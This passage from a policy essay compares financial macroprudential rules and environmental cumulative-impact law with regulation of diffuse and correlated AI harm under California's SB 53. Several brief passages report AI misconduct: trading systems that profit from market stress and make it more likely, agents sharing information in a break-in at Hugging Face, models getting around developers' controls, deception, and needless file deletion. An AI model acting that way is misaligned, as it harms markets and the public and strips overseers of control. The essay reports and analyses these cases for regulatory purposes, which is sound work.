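*Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) turned the idea into a procedure. A microprudential regulator sets each bank's requirements by that bank's own risk, ignoring correlations between banks. A macroprudential regulator first decides how large a loss the whole system may risk, then sets each bank's requirements by how much that bank adds to the system's risk. Two banks with equally risky loans could face different requirements if only one had lent to the same borrowers as everyone else.

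The two approaches can conflict. Borio recalls that in the early 1990s one U.S. bank supervisor tightened its standards for property lending, and the Federal Reserve worried that this would increase overall risk.

### The tools regulators built

After the crisis, regulators required the largest international banks to hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets (assets counted in proportion to their riskiness). This capital, which is mostly equity, helps the banks absorb losses. They need more of it than other banks because their failure would do more damage to everyone else.

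A second requirement, the countercyclical buffer, follows Crockett's advice about good years. Regulators can raise it, usually up to 2.5%, when lending grows dangerously fast. They can cut it in a downturn so that banks can take losses without selling assets or refusing loans.

System-wide stress tests examine how firms' responses to a shock would affect one another. The Bank of England ran one with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, and published the results in November 2024. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks in a crisis than the banks planned to lend them, a mismatch that a regulator could not have found by reading any one firm's plan.

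The Federal Reserve's yearly tests are less ambitious. They put large banks through the same imaginary recession but mostly assess each one separately. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes capital requirements steadier, but a newly discovered weakness will at first have only half its effect on them. Public comment may correct errors in the models, but it may also help banks find out which assets do well in the tests. If they all buy those assets, they will become more alike.

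### What CoVaR measures

The usual measure of a single bank's risk is its value at risk (VaR). If a bank has a weekly 99% VaR of 10%, it should lose more than 10% in only one week out of a hundred. VaR doesn't show whether other banks would also suffer large losses that week.

In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008) proposed measuring the value at risk (VaR) of the whole financial system when one institution is in a given state. They calculate this conditional VaR, or CoVaR, once for a week in which the institution's loss equals its own VaR and again for a week in which its result is at its median. The difference, ΔCoVaR, is the increase in the system's risk associated with trouble at that institution.

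If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% figure is:

ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the system's losses and ρ is the correlation between the institution's losses and the system's. The institution's own volatility does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the system's weekly losses have a standard deviation of 3%. Northern Bank's losses have a standard deviation of 8% and a correlation with the system of 0.2, while the figures for Southern Bank are 4% and 0.8. Northern's VaR is about 19%, twice Southern's 9%. But Northern's ΔCoVaR is 1.4 percentage points and Southern's is 5.6, so trouble at Southern, the less volatile bank, is a much worse sign for the rest of the system.

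Losses in a crisis don't follow a normal distribution, so Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated the relationship in bad weeks directly, from the share prices of 1,823 financial companies between 1971 and 2013. For the leading U.S. institutions at the end of 2006, they found only a weak link between a company's VaR and its ΔCoVaR. Companies that were larger, more leveraged or more reliant on short-term funding tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR later.

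ΔCoVaR also treats a group of small institutions that move together as a serious risk. If a large bank split into a hundred identical small ones, each would have the same percentage ΔCoVaR as the original, because they would all still get into trouble together. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such institutions "systemic as part of a herd". A single-incident threshold can miss a large event that is split into a hundred small ones, because they may all fall below the threshold.

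A high ΔCoVaR doesn't prove that one bank's trouble causes another's, since a recession might hurt both. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise regulators against using the measure as an explicit target or to set taxes on systemic risk. They found that a forward-looking version based on data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR realised during the crisis. But they first published the paper in September 2008, when they already knew which kinds of institution had got into trouble. ΔCoVaR also doesn't predict when a crisis will start.

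### The MetLife judgment

Companies other than banks can also endanger the financial system. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of U.S. financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision, a step known as designation. To do so, it must find that the company's financial distress, or its size, connections or mix of activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

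In December 2014 the Council voted 9–1 to designate the insurer MetLife because of the harm its financial distress could cause. MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). Collyer held that the Council had departed from its own published guidance, without admitting it, by not assessing how likely MetLife was to become distressed and not showing that its distress would significantly damage the economy. She also faulted the Council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

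Part of the Council's case was that diffuse losses, even "relatively modest" ones, could destabilise markets if many institutions responded by adjusting their balance sheets at once, much as the banks do in the forced-sale example. Collyer objected that the Council never projected how large the losses would be, which institutions would have to respond or how the market would become unstable as a result.

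The two sides also disagreed about collateral, the assets a borrower pledges to its lenders. MetLife wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from the amount others stood to lose. The Council replied that selling the collateral could push prices down and hurt other holders of the same assets. That reasoning is sound, but the Council didn't estimate how much the collateral would protect lenders or how much damage selling it would do.

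An AI regulator acting against correlated failures could face the same demand for numbers, but the judgment doesn't rule out such action. Collyer held the Council to promises in its own guidance, and noted that the Council's reasoning would have suited the other ground for designation, which concerns a company's size and connections. A legislature could write an AI law that requires only evidence of size and connections. The government appealed but settled in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

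### The Council after MetLife

The Council has changed its approach twice since the judgment. In 2019 it decided to look first at risky activities across the industry and to designate companies only as a last resort, after estimating the costs and the likelihood of distress. It dropped these restrictions in 2023, then proposed in March 2026 to bring them back (Federal Register, 2026).

The proposal would also raise the threshold for designation. The 2023 standard covered events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The new standard would require impairment great enough to inflict "severe damage" on the economy. The Council would also consider whether regulation threatens stability by slowing economic growth.

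Starting with activities makes sense for correlated failures, because a practice shared by a thousand small firms can be dangerous even if no single firm is. But the Council has little power over activities. It can recommend that other regulators act, and under the proposal it could formally ask a regulator how it planned to respond to a risk.

The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform argues in *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026) that the Financial Stability Oversight Council's proposed guidance would erode its authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) as more transparent and tailored. In July the Council was still working on the final version.

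By March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council had not designated a nonbank company in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The auditors accepted the explanation that there were no candidates to discuss, and noted that other committees were still watching for threats.

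### How well the tools have worked

Large banks have much more capital than they had in 2007, and they kept lending when the COVID-19 pandemic hit in March 2020. This is encouraging, but central banks also bought enormous amounts of assets and governments supported borrowers, so nobody knows how the banks would have managed without that help.

Forced selling has continued outside the banks. In September 2022, the price of British government bonds fell sharply. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to these bonds, and they had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

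A fixed threshold also failed in the United States. A 2018 law freed most banks with less than $250 billion in assets from many of the stricter rules. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. Two days later, officials invoked a legal exception for systemic risk to protect all of its depositors, though they had not treated the bank as a danger to the system before it collapsed.

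Regulators find it hard to act before a crisis, partly because the costs come first and the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. The Federal Reserve, for example, kept its countercyclical capital buffer at zero through 2024, so it had none to release when the pandemic began. The Bank of England had raised its buffer to 1% before the pandemic and was able to cut it in March 2020.

### What financial regulators have said about AI

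Financial regulators have begun to apply this way of thinking to AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also warned that many firms might misjudge the same risks if they used models with a common weakness. Reliance on a few AI suppliers, it added, could become a systemic risk. In one of its scenarios, trading systems learn that they can profit from market stress and act to make it more likely.

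The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, raised similar concerns about correlated trading and concentrated suppliers in 2024. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and were short of data. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), the U.S. oversight council now has a working group on AI, which briefed members in July 2026. At that meeting, members also discussed AI's effects on labour and capital markets.

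These warnings describe a possibility, and no regulator has yet attributed a financial crisis to AI models acting alike. In the simulated market, false comments misled all the AI traders at once, which supports the concern about trading.

The EU has gone further in addressing dependence by letting its financial regulators directly oversee technology suppliers that many financial firms rely on. This power comes from DORA, the law with the rule on recurring incidents. In November 2025 the regulators named the first group of suppliers, which included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Suppliers qualify based on how much the financial system depends on them, so one can be named before it has caused any incident.

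### How far the analogy holds

AI oversight lacks most of the information that makes macroprudential regulation possible. Regulators can use balance sheets to see what each bank owns and owes, and how much its holdings overlap with those of other banks. There is no comparable record of which AI models hospitals, software companies and government offices depend on, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to supply one.

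Finance also has a common unit of loss. Adrian and Brunnermeier could compare an insurer with a property company because both had years of weekly share prices. AI can contribute to deaths, false beliefs, stolen money and a loss of political influence, and people do not generally agree on how to weigh these harms against each other. This matters less for some kinds of harm. For example, a regulator could calculate something like ΔCoVaR for wrong medical doses if it had regular counts from enough hospitals.

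Those counts would be hard to get because AI regulators have few powers to collect routine data. Bank supervisors, by contrast, receive regular reports from every bank, including information that is not made public.

Even regular totals might not be enough. The BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) criticized many indicators of financial stability for merely adding up data about single firms, which showed neither how the risks were distributed nor how firms would affect one another. A state report that adds up AI incidents would have the same weakness unless it also recorded which model each incident involved and what caused it.

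The mechanism differs too. Forced sales spread because all banks face the same market price, so one bank's sale reduces the value of another's assets. A chatbot that recommends a wrong dose in one hospital doesn't make the same error more likely in the next. The comparison with banks works better for AI traders in one market, or for agents that share information, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. Hospitals that use the same model do have a common exposure, though, which Crockett considered the more frequent source of crises.

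Macroprudential regulation is therefore a good precedent for rules about correlated failure but a poor one for rules about diffuse harm. Crockett was willing to let individual banks fail as long as the system survived, and wanted deposit insurance to protect their customers. A regulator who took the same view of AI would worry about a flaw that might injure 50,000 people in one year out of a hundred, but would leave a chatbot that reliably injures 500 people a year to consumer protection law.

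The most useful part of the precedent for gradual disempowerment is Crockett's warning that risk can build up while every indicator looks good. Financial booms eventually end, and regulators then learn from the losses what they missed, but people could lose influence to AI for decades without a crash to reveal it.

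## How does environmental law count small impacts together?

Environmental regulators also face damage that builds up gradually. A coastal marsh can disappear through hundreds of small building projects, none large enough to call a disaster. Since the 1970s, lawmakers have tried two main remedies. Some laws require officials to study a project's effects together with those of everything else in the area. Others limit the total damage and divide the allowed amount among those who cause it.

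### Results that nobody chose

The economist Alfred Kahn named the problem in a 1966 article, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) retells his example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep the service, but nobody asked them. They usually travelled by car, bus or plane, and the railway could not survive on the remaining trips. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's general point that a hundred consumers can bring about an outcome they would not have voted for.

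Odum, an environmental scientist, found the same pattern in Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 as landowners and officials converted one small tract at a time. In the Florida Everglades, the small decisions were to add one more drainage canal, road, retirement village or well. Odum thought this happened because people settled each case locally and no higher authority ever considered the larger question.

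Small decisions often add up to something people like, such as a street full of good shops. Kahn's argument applies only where people would have rejected the total if asked. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes, but offered no survey to support this.

### How an assessment works

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), U.S. federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or permit them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules for these studies. It defined a project's cumulative impact as its own effect added to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. Under this definition, cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

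Take a valley that had 1,000 hectares of wetland in 1950 and has 600 today. A company wants to drain 6 hectares to build a warehouse. An assessor would go through four steps:

1. **Choose what to protect.** If the concern is the ducks that breed in the valley, the assessor has to study all the wetland they use, not just the building site.
2. **Set a baseline.** Here it is the 1,000 hectares of 1950.
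3. **Add up the actions.** Earlier projects drained 400 hectares, the warehouse would drain 6, and a road and a housing estate that already have plans would drain another 34. The total is 440.
4. **Judge whether the result is significant.** The valley would have 560 hectares left. If biologists think the ducks need 550, it is close to the limit.

The warehouse looks harmless by itself, because it would drain only 1% of the remaining wetland. But the assessment shows that the valley will soon have lost 44% of the wetland it once had. The agency could still approve the warehouse, because NEPA requires it to study the effects but not to reach a particular decision.

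### Ireland's bogs

A 1985 European Union directive required environmental assessments for projects likely to have significant effects because of their nature, size or location, and let member states set thresholds for certain types of project. Ireland exempted projects below its thresholds of 70 hectares for planting new forests, 50 for extracting peat and 100 for reclaiming land.

In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice found that Ireland had exceeded its discretion with its thresholds for all three, because they considered only size and ignored the cumulative effect of projects. A small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place, and developers could escape assessment by splitting a large project into small ones.

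Ireland did have an aggregation rule for forestry, which counted a new plantation together with any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But it didn't combine the plantations of different applicants. Pettigo Plateau, a rare intact bog, covered about 2,097 hectares, so thirty developers planting 69.9 hectares each could have covered all of it without one assessment. The EU's rule on recurring computer failures has the same gap, because each bank adds up only its own incidents.

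The court held that a threshold may not in practice exempt every project of a certain type unless those projects together are unlikely to have significant effects. Ireland did not deny that it had never assessed a peat project, even though machines had greatly increased small-scale extraction. In the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in archaeological remains, a survey had found 59 newly reclaimed sites averaging 4.3 hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold. Ireland replied that the sites together covered less than 1% of the Burren, but the judges still thought their combined effects were likely to be significant.

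Ireland also objected that nobody had proved any abuse of the thresholds. The court said proof was unnecessary, because the wording of the Irish rules was itself at fault and the directive aimed to prevent damage. A critic of SB 53 could make the court's argument to legislators, but probably not to a judge. Ireland lost because EU law obliged it to assess any project likely to have significant effects, and no comparable law obliges California to count small AI harms.

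The court rejected one complaint, in which the European Commission said that intensive sheep farming was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. It agreed that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but found that the Commission had not shown that it was a "project". Ireland had called it absurd to make farmers seek consent whenever they wanted more sheep. Gradual disempowerment resembles the sheep farming more than the bogs, because a ministry that lets AI draft a few more regulations each year may never start anything that an assessor would call a project.

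The EU amended the directive in 1997 to require member states to consider the combined effects of projects. Irish authorities now also examine projects case by case, a practice covered in Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025).

### The Blueberry River judgment

The ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia, joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their rights to hunt, trap and fish, but lets the government "take up" land for purposes such as mining and logging. Over several decades the province approved wells, roads, pipelines and logging across their territory. Blueberry River argued that these approvals had together broken the treaty, whereas earlier treaty cases had each challenged a single permit or regulation.

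In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia agreed. By January 2016, 73% of the territory lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and 84% within 500 metres. By September 2018, the figures were 85% and 91%. Some of the increase may have come from the later data also including trails, recreation sites and communities. Burke thought either set of figures was significant.

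The two sides also disagreed about how much land to count in the total. According to the province, loggers had harvested only 11% of the core of the territory in 40 years, or 200,000 of 1.8 million hectares. Blueberry River's lawyers pointed out that much of the 1.8 million was lakes, rivers and other areas that nobody could log. Burke concluded that logging, roads and oil and gas development had probably affected between 50% and 75% of the core. Burke's estimate is higher partly because it includes roads and wells, but the province's choice of total had also made the damage look much smaller.

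The baseline for old forest was the amount expected under natural conditions. In one central district, forest more than 140 years old covered 9% of the land, compared with an expected 17% to 33%. Forest more than 250 years old was expected to cover 6% to 12%, but there was none.

The province argued that not every disturbance harms wildlife, and that members of the community still hunted and fished. Burke replied that weighing the evidence was "not a mathematical exercise". Members had testified that they had to travel further, found fewer animals and could no longer drink from the creeks. She found that the "tipping point has been reached", and did not have to identify which permit was responsible.

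Burke declared that the province had infringed the community's treaty rights and could no longer authorise activities that infringed them. She suspended the ban on these authorisations for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. The province announced that it would not appeal (Government of British Columbia, 2021).

Proving cumulative harm took a long time. The province had known of the community's concerns for at least a decade, and the trial ran from May 2019 to November 2020. Evidence of cumulative harm also may not help people who challenge a single project. Bennett Jones' *No Standing Without Specifics* (2026) describes a June 2026 decision by Alberta's Court of Appeal against another First Nation, which wanted to challenge approvals for an oilfield waste facility. The judges required evidence of how that project would directly affect the community and did not accept evidence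 of cumulative effects as a substitute.

### The cap that followed

In January 2023, British Columbia and the Blueberry River First Nations agreed to limit new land disturbance by the oil and gas industry to 750 hectares a year. That is about half the earlier rate, according to the *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop*, a presentation by the province's energy ministry (EMLI). The province's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) bars the energy regulator from authorising disturbance above the cap. Larger holders of drilling rights share half of the allowance in proportion to their holdings. The regulator distributes the rest, partly according to how well companies minimise cumulative effects.

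Splitting a project doesn't help a company under a cap on land disturbance, because ten one-hectare sites use as much of the allowance as one ten-hectare site. Companies can still drill new wells on existing sites. "It's not a cap on production, it's a cap on land disturbance," Premier David Eby said, as quoted by BOE Report (2023).

The cap counts only the land companies clear, while the judgment's 85% figure counted all land within 250 metres of a disturbance. A square one-hectare site in untouched forest puts about 31 hectares within that distance. If companies used the whole cap for isolated sites like this, they would affect about 23,000 hectares a year, or 0.6% of the territory. A site of the same size beside an existing road would affect much less new land but use just as much of the cap. To discourage isolated sites, the agreement protects some areas and charges $60,000 per hectare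 in others.

The people the cap protects can also waive it. In March 2025, the Blueberry River First Nations (2025) exempted six permits for the energy company Petronas from it. But the agreement has not ended the conflict. The community sued the province in July 2024 over the first local plan under the agreement, according to Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues (2024) in *Blueberry River First Nations files claim against B.C. for the Gundy Plan*.

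### Dividing a river's load

The U.S. Clean Water Act of 1972 has a more general system for sharing a limit. When a river is too polluted to meet its quality standard, the state must calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most of a pollutant that the river can receive each day and still meet the standard. The state then divides it up:

TMDL = sum of point-source shares + sum of diffuse-source shares + margin of safety

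Point sources are identifiable outlets, such as a factory's pipe. Diffuse sources include farm runoff, and their share also covers natural pollution. The margin of safety allows for errors in the calculation.

Imagine a river that carries a million cubic metres of water a day and may contain at most 0.1 grams of phosphorus per cubic metre. Its limit is 100 kilograms a day, but it now receives 140. The state might divide the limit like this:

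| Source | Phosphorus now (kg a day) | Share of the limit (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage plant | 50 | 25 |
| Factory | 20 | 10 |
| Farm runoff and natural sources | 70 | 55 |
| Margin of safety | – | 10 |
| **Total** | **140** | **100** |

No source in the table discharges 100 kilograms alone, so a rule that applied only to sources above that amount would miss all of them. The TMDL includes every source, and if a company proposes a second factory, the state has to fit that factory's share within the same 100 kilograms.

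The system is much weaker for diffuse sources. The sewage plant and the factory need federal or state permits, which must reflect their shares, but the Act doesn't require permits for most farm runoff. If the farms changed nothing, the river would still receive 105 kilograms a day after the plant and the factory had met their targets. In a 2013 U.S. Government Accountability Office survey of long-established TMDLs, state officials reported that 83% had met their targets for point sources, but only 20% had met their targets for diffuse sources.

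States were also slow to act, producing few TMDLs until environmental groups began to sue in the 1980s and 1990s. Because a state starts with waters that already fail water quality standards, the limit often comes after the damage.

### Why assessments often fail

Canada has required cumulative assessments of major projects since 1995. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, Duinker and Greig (2006) argued that the practice was so poor that continuing it might do more harm than good. One reason was that the company proposing a project, which wanted approval, usually carried out the assessment. Assessors also rarely knew how much damage an ecosystem could take, and they accounted poorly for future projects. Duinker and Greig wanted governments to assess whole regions instead. British Columbia's failure in *Yahey* fits their criticism, since the province had processes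 for considering cumulative effects but no effective way to enforce limits.

Baselines can also shift. The biologist Daniel Pauly observed in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so nobody notices the full decline. In the valley example, an assessor who started from today's 600 hectares would report a coming loss of 7%, not 44%. If officials kept approving projects because each would drain only 1% of the remaining wetland, half of it would be gone after 69 projects.

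### The retreat in the United States

In 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the Council on Environmental Quality removed the 1978 definition of cumulative impact, arguing that agencies and courts had read the definition so broadly that studies had become too long. The Biden administration restored cumulative effects to the rules in 2022. In February 2025, after Trump returned to office, the Council announced that it was withdrawing all its NEPA rules, and the repeal took effect that April.

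In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what agencies have to study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved it had written a 3,600-page study, but had not fully examined the effects of extra drilling in the basin or of refining the oil elsewhere. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that NEPA doesn't require an agency to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, and that courts should defer to agencies on how far a study should extend.

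There is a reasonable case for letting each agency consider only its own project. The board couldn't regulate oil wells or refineries, and a study that has to follow every consequence may never end. But if every agency does this, nobody may consider the total, which was Odum's complaint. Duinker and Greig's proposal would avoid both problems, because a regional authority could study the total once instead of asking every applicant to do so.

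Federal agencies now follow their own procedures, without a common definition of cumulative impact. NEPA still requires them to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of a project, and a 1976 Supreme Court decision requires an agency to consider related proposals together if they are pending before it at the same time and would have a cumulative effect on a region. California's environmental law still requires cumulative assessments. The repeal did not affect TMDLs, because they come from a different statute.

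### Whether AI harm has a river

The comparison works fairly well for the chatbot that gives wrong doses. The patients in a state would correspond to the river, the rate of dosing injuries without chatbots to the baseline, and one serious injury to the unit of load. Regulators wouldn't have to trace every injury to a particular conversation. States already use models to estimate how much phosphorus comes from farms, and studies like those done on Vioxx could estimate how many injuries come from chatbots.

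But serious injuries have no harmless level, unlike phosphorus in a river, so a limit on them would be a decision about how much harm to accept in exchange for a product's benefits. Science alone couldn't determine that limit. The baseline would also become harder to estimate as chatbots spread, because there would be fewer patients and doctors who don't use them.

Environmental law is a better precedent for diffuse harm than for correlated failure. A cap on expected injuries would do little about correlated failure, because a rare disaster may add no more to the average than a steady trickle of injuries. Small misaligned actions are also hard to add up, since a needlessly deleted file and a biased safety study should not count equally.

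Gradual disempowerment has no obvious unit of measurement. Its baseline would probably shift too, because people who grew up with AI making most decisions might not see this as a loss. As in Ithaca, most people might have voted against the result if asked.

Legal scholars have already adapted environmental assessment to related technologies. In *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, Froomkin (2015) proposed impact notices for surveillance projects. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed that police publish impact statements before they adopt predictive software. In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group, suggested similar assessments for automated systems across government. These proposals mostly concern one system or one agency at a time, so they could miss the combined impact, like the assessments Duinker and Greig criticised. Kolt's comparison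 of AI harm to carbon emissions is closer to the idea of a shared load, but no one yet seems to have proposed in detail a TMDL for AI, which would divide a fixed total among developers.

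## What speaks for keeping the threshold narrow?

Regulators can add up small harms, as they do for phosphorus in rivers, but a law on frontier AI may not be the right place to do it. A narrow law is easier to obey and to pass, and a gap in SB 53 would do little damage if other laws filled it.

### A number that developers can apply

SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so developers need to know in advance what it requires. The threshold of 50 people in a single incident is specific enough for them to assess. They can ask whether their model could help someone release a nerve agent in a train station, estimate how many people would be hurt, and test the model for the relevant skills. A duty to prevent "harm to society" would be much harder to assess. Companies might disagree about whether it covers students who stop learning to write, and an official who disliked a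 company could call its interpretation a violation.

This is a good argument against vague duties, but a yearly count of serious injuries would be as exact as a count per incident. SB 53 is also vague in places. For example, it doesn't define "incident", and LawAI thinks developers can't judge with confidence whether a model's deception shows the increase in catastrophic risk that would make it reportable.

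### Tracing harm to one model

A law that counted injuries over a year would need a way to decide which ones a model had caused, and the cause of diffuse harm is rarely clear. Suppose a teenager becomes depressed after a year of talking to three chatbots, scrolling through a social network and sleeping badly. Nobody may ever know how much each contributed. If one of the chatbots runs on a freely downloadable model, that model's developer may have no record of the conversations.

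The problem is worse for gradual disempowerment, which has so many contributors that it would be arbitrary to blame one developer.

How much proof of causation a law needs depends on what the law does. A court must connect an injury to a product before it makes a company pay, but a legislature can require companies to measure signs of harm among their users without blaming them for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published such measurements voluntarily. Starting these measurements early also matters because, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for advanced AI models, information about what led to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices the incident.

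### An alarm that never stops

If developers had to report every serious injury, the chatbot that injures 500 people a year would generate about ten reports a week. Officials might stop reading them closely and miss one about a nerve agent. A single-incident threshold keeps reports rare enough for officials to act on.

But an alarm could respond only to unusual changes in the rate of harm, as Gomez and colleagues propose. Suppose there are usually 500 injuries a year, and the alarm goes off only in weeks with 20 or more. If the injuries are independent, chance alone would trigger it about once in nine years. If a faulty update doubled the injury rate, the alarm would go off in nearly half of all weeks, and officials would probably learn of the change within a month. They would still have to decide separately whether the usual 500 injuries a year were acceptable.

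### Getting a law passed

The case for a narrow definition is that legislators can widen it later, whereas a broad one protects nobody if the bill is vetoed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that with SB 53, California chose to start with transparency and build the evidence for future rules, without restricting what companies may develop. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and says that much of it codifies practices they already claimed to follow. Anthropic endorsed the final bill, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, while the more ambitious SB 1047 was vetoed. New York and Illinois then copied SB 53's definition.

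Nobody has shown, however, that SB 53 passed because of the word "single". SB 1047 also concerned attacks, crimes and mass casualties, and Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them, not that it counted too many kinds of harm. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he signed SB 243, a law about chatbots and suicide, so he was willing to regulate at least one diffuse harm.

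One weakness of the plan to gather evidence first is that SB 53 will produce evidence mainly about the risks it defines. If companies never have to look for diffuse harm, their reports won't help lawmakers decide later whether to regulate it.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Lawmakers could also keep the list of harms narrow but require reports at an earlier stage. A California executive order directs state officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers cases like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI proposes that developers report any theft of an unreleased model's weights, any case where a model gets around its developer's controls, and any cyberattack a model carries out on its own, whether or not harm results.

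A rule like this would have covered the break-in, which a broader casualty count would have missed because nobody is known to have been hurt. It could also help with small misaligned actions. If OpenAI had reported each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges, officials could have looked for a pattern.

It would do nothing about wrong doses, though, because the chatbot doesn't evade any controls and the injury may be the first sign of a problem. It would also miss a ministry's growing reliance on a model that does what the ministry wants.

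### When safety covers everything

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines a more general worry, that "safety" loses its meaning as people apply it to more things. Psychologists call the gradual widening of words about harm "concept creep". "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children, but people now use it for milder acts and for adults' behaviour at work.

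Fearnley and Habli start from a common engineering definition of a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They find that AI safety has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as lower emotional wellbeing. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the U.S. workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless". Companies might also present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

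They still think that a very narrow definition could miss real and pressing harms, and that a wider one could push developers to state which harms they have considered and why.

The argument is also weaker against some diffuse harms than others. Even the old engineering definition covers a wrong dose of medicine, which injures someone's body, but it doesn't cover lost political influence. According to Fearnley and Habli, it also excludes much of the concern about losing control of a superintelligent AI, so people who want the law to focus on that danger can't raise the concept creep objection only against other people's concerns.

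In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make the related objection that every list of AI risks reflects someone's choices about what to name and measure. They argue that attention to dramatic incidents like the break-in sidelines questions about people's rights and about who is responsible.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to keep special AI laws narrow. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic intervention. They expect its downsides, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies.

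For catastrophic risks, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) recommends resilience, which it defines as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, installed security patches faster and paid people to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Against biological attacks, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

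Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harm that hasn't yet happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A law that stopped a company from releasing a model because people might lose influence over several decades would have at least the first feature and probably the second. On this view, governments should deal with such worries through ordinary policy on work, health and education.

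But the argument is against restrictions, and a duty to measure and report harm restricts very little. Kapoor and Narayanan describe transparency and auditing as common ground between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, also points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as misinformation and lost jobs.

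Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the U.S. government's efforts on resilience have been underwhelming, partly because many agencies would have to work together. Gradual disempowerment poses a further difficulty, because resilience depends on capable institutions that respond to the public, and the theory predicts that people will lose them.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Under the EU AI Act, a risk can count as "systemic" because of an AI model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy. The definition, which differs from the one used in finance, also mentions "society as a whole". It sets no minimum number of casualties and requires no incident, so it looks much better suited to diffuse and cumulative harm than SB 53. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models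 to assess and reduce these risks.

However, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* call this the core of the definition, and assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the resulting duties. Wrong dosage advice might not qualify, because a weaker chatbot could make the same mistake, and probably would more often. The risk of a model changing millions of people's beliefs would fit better.

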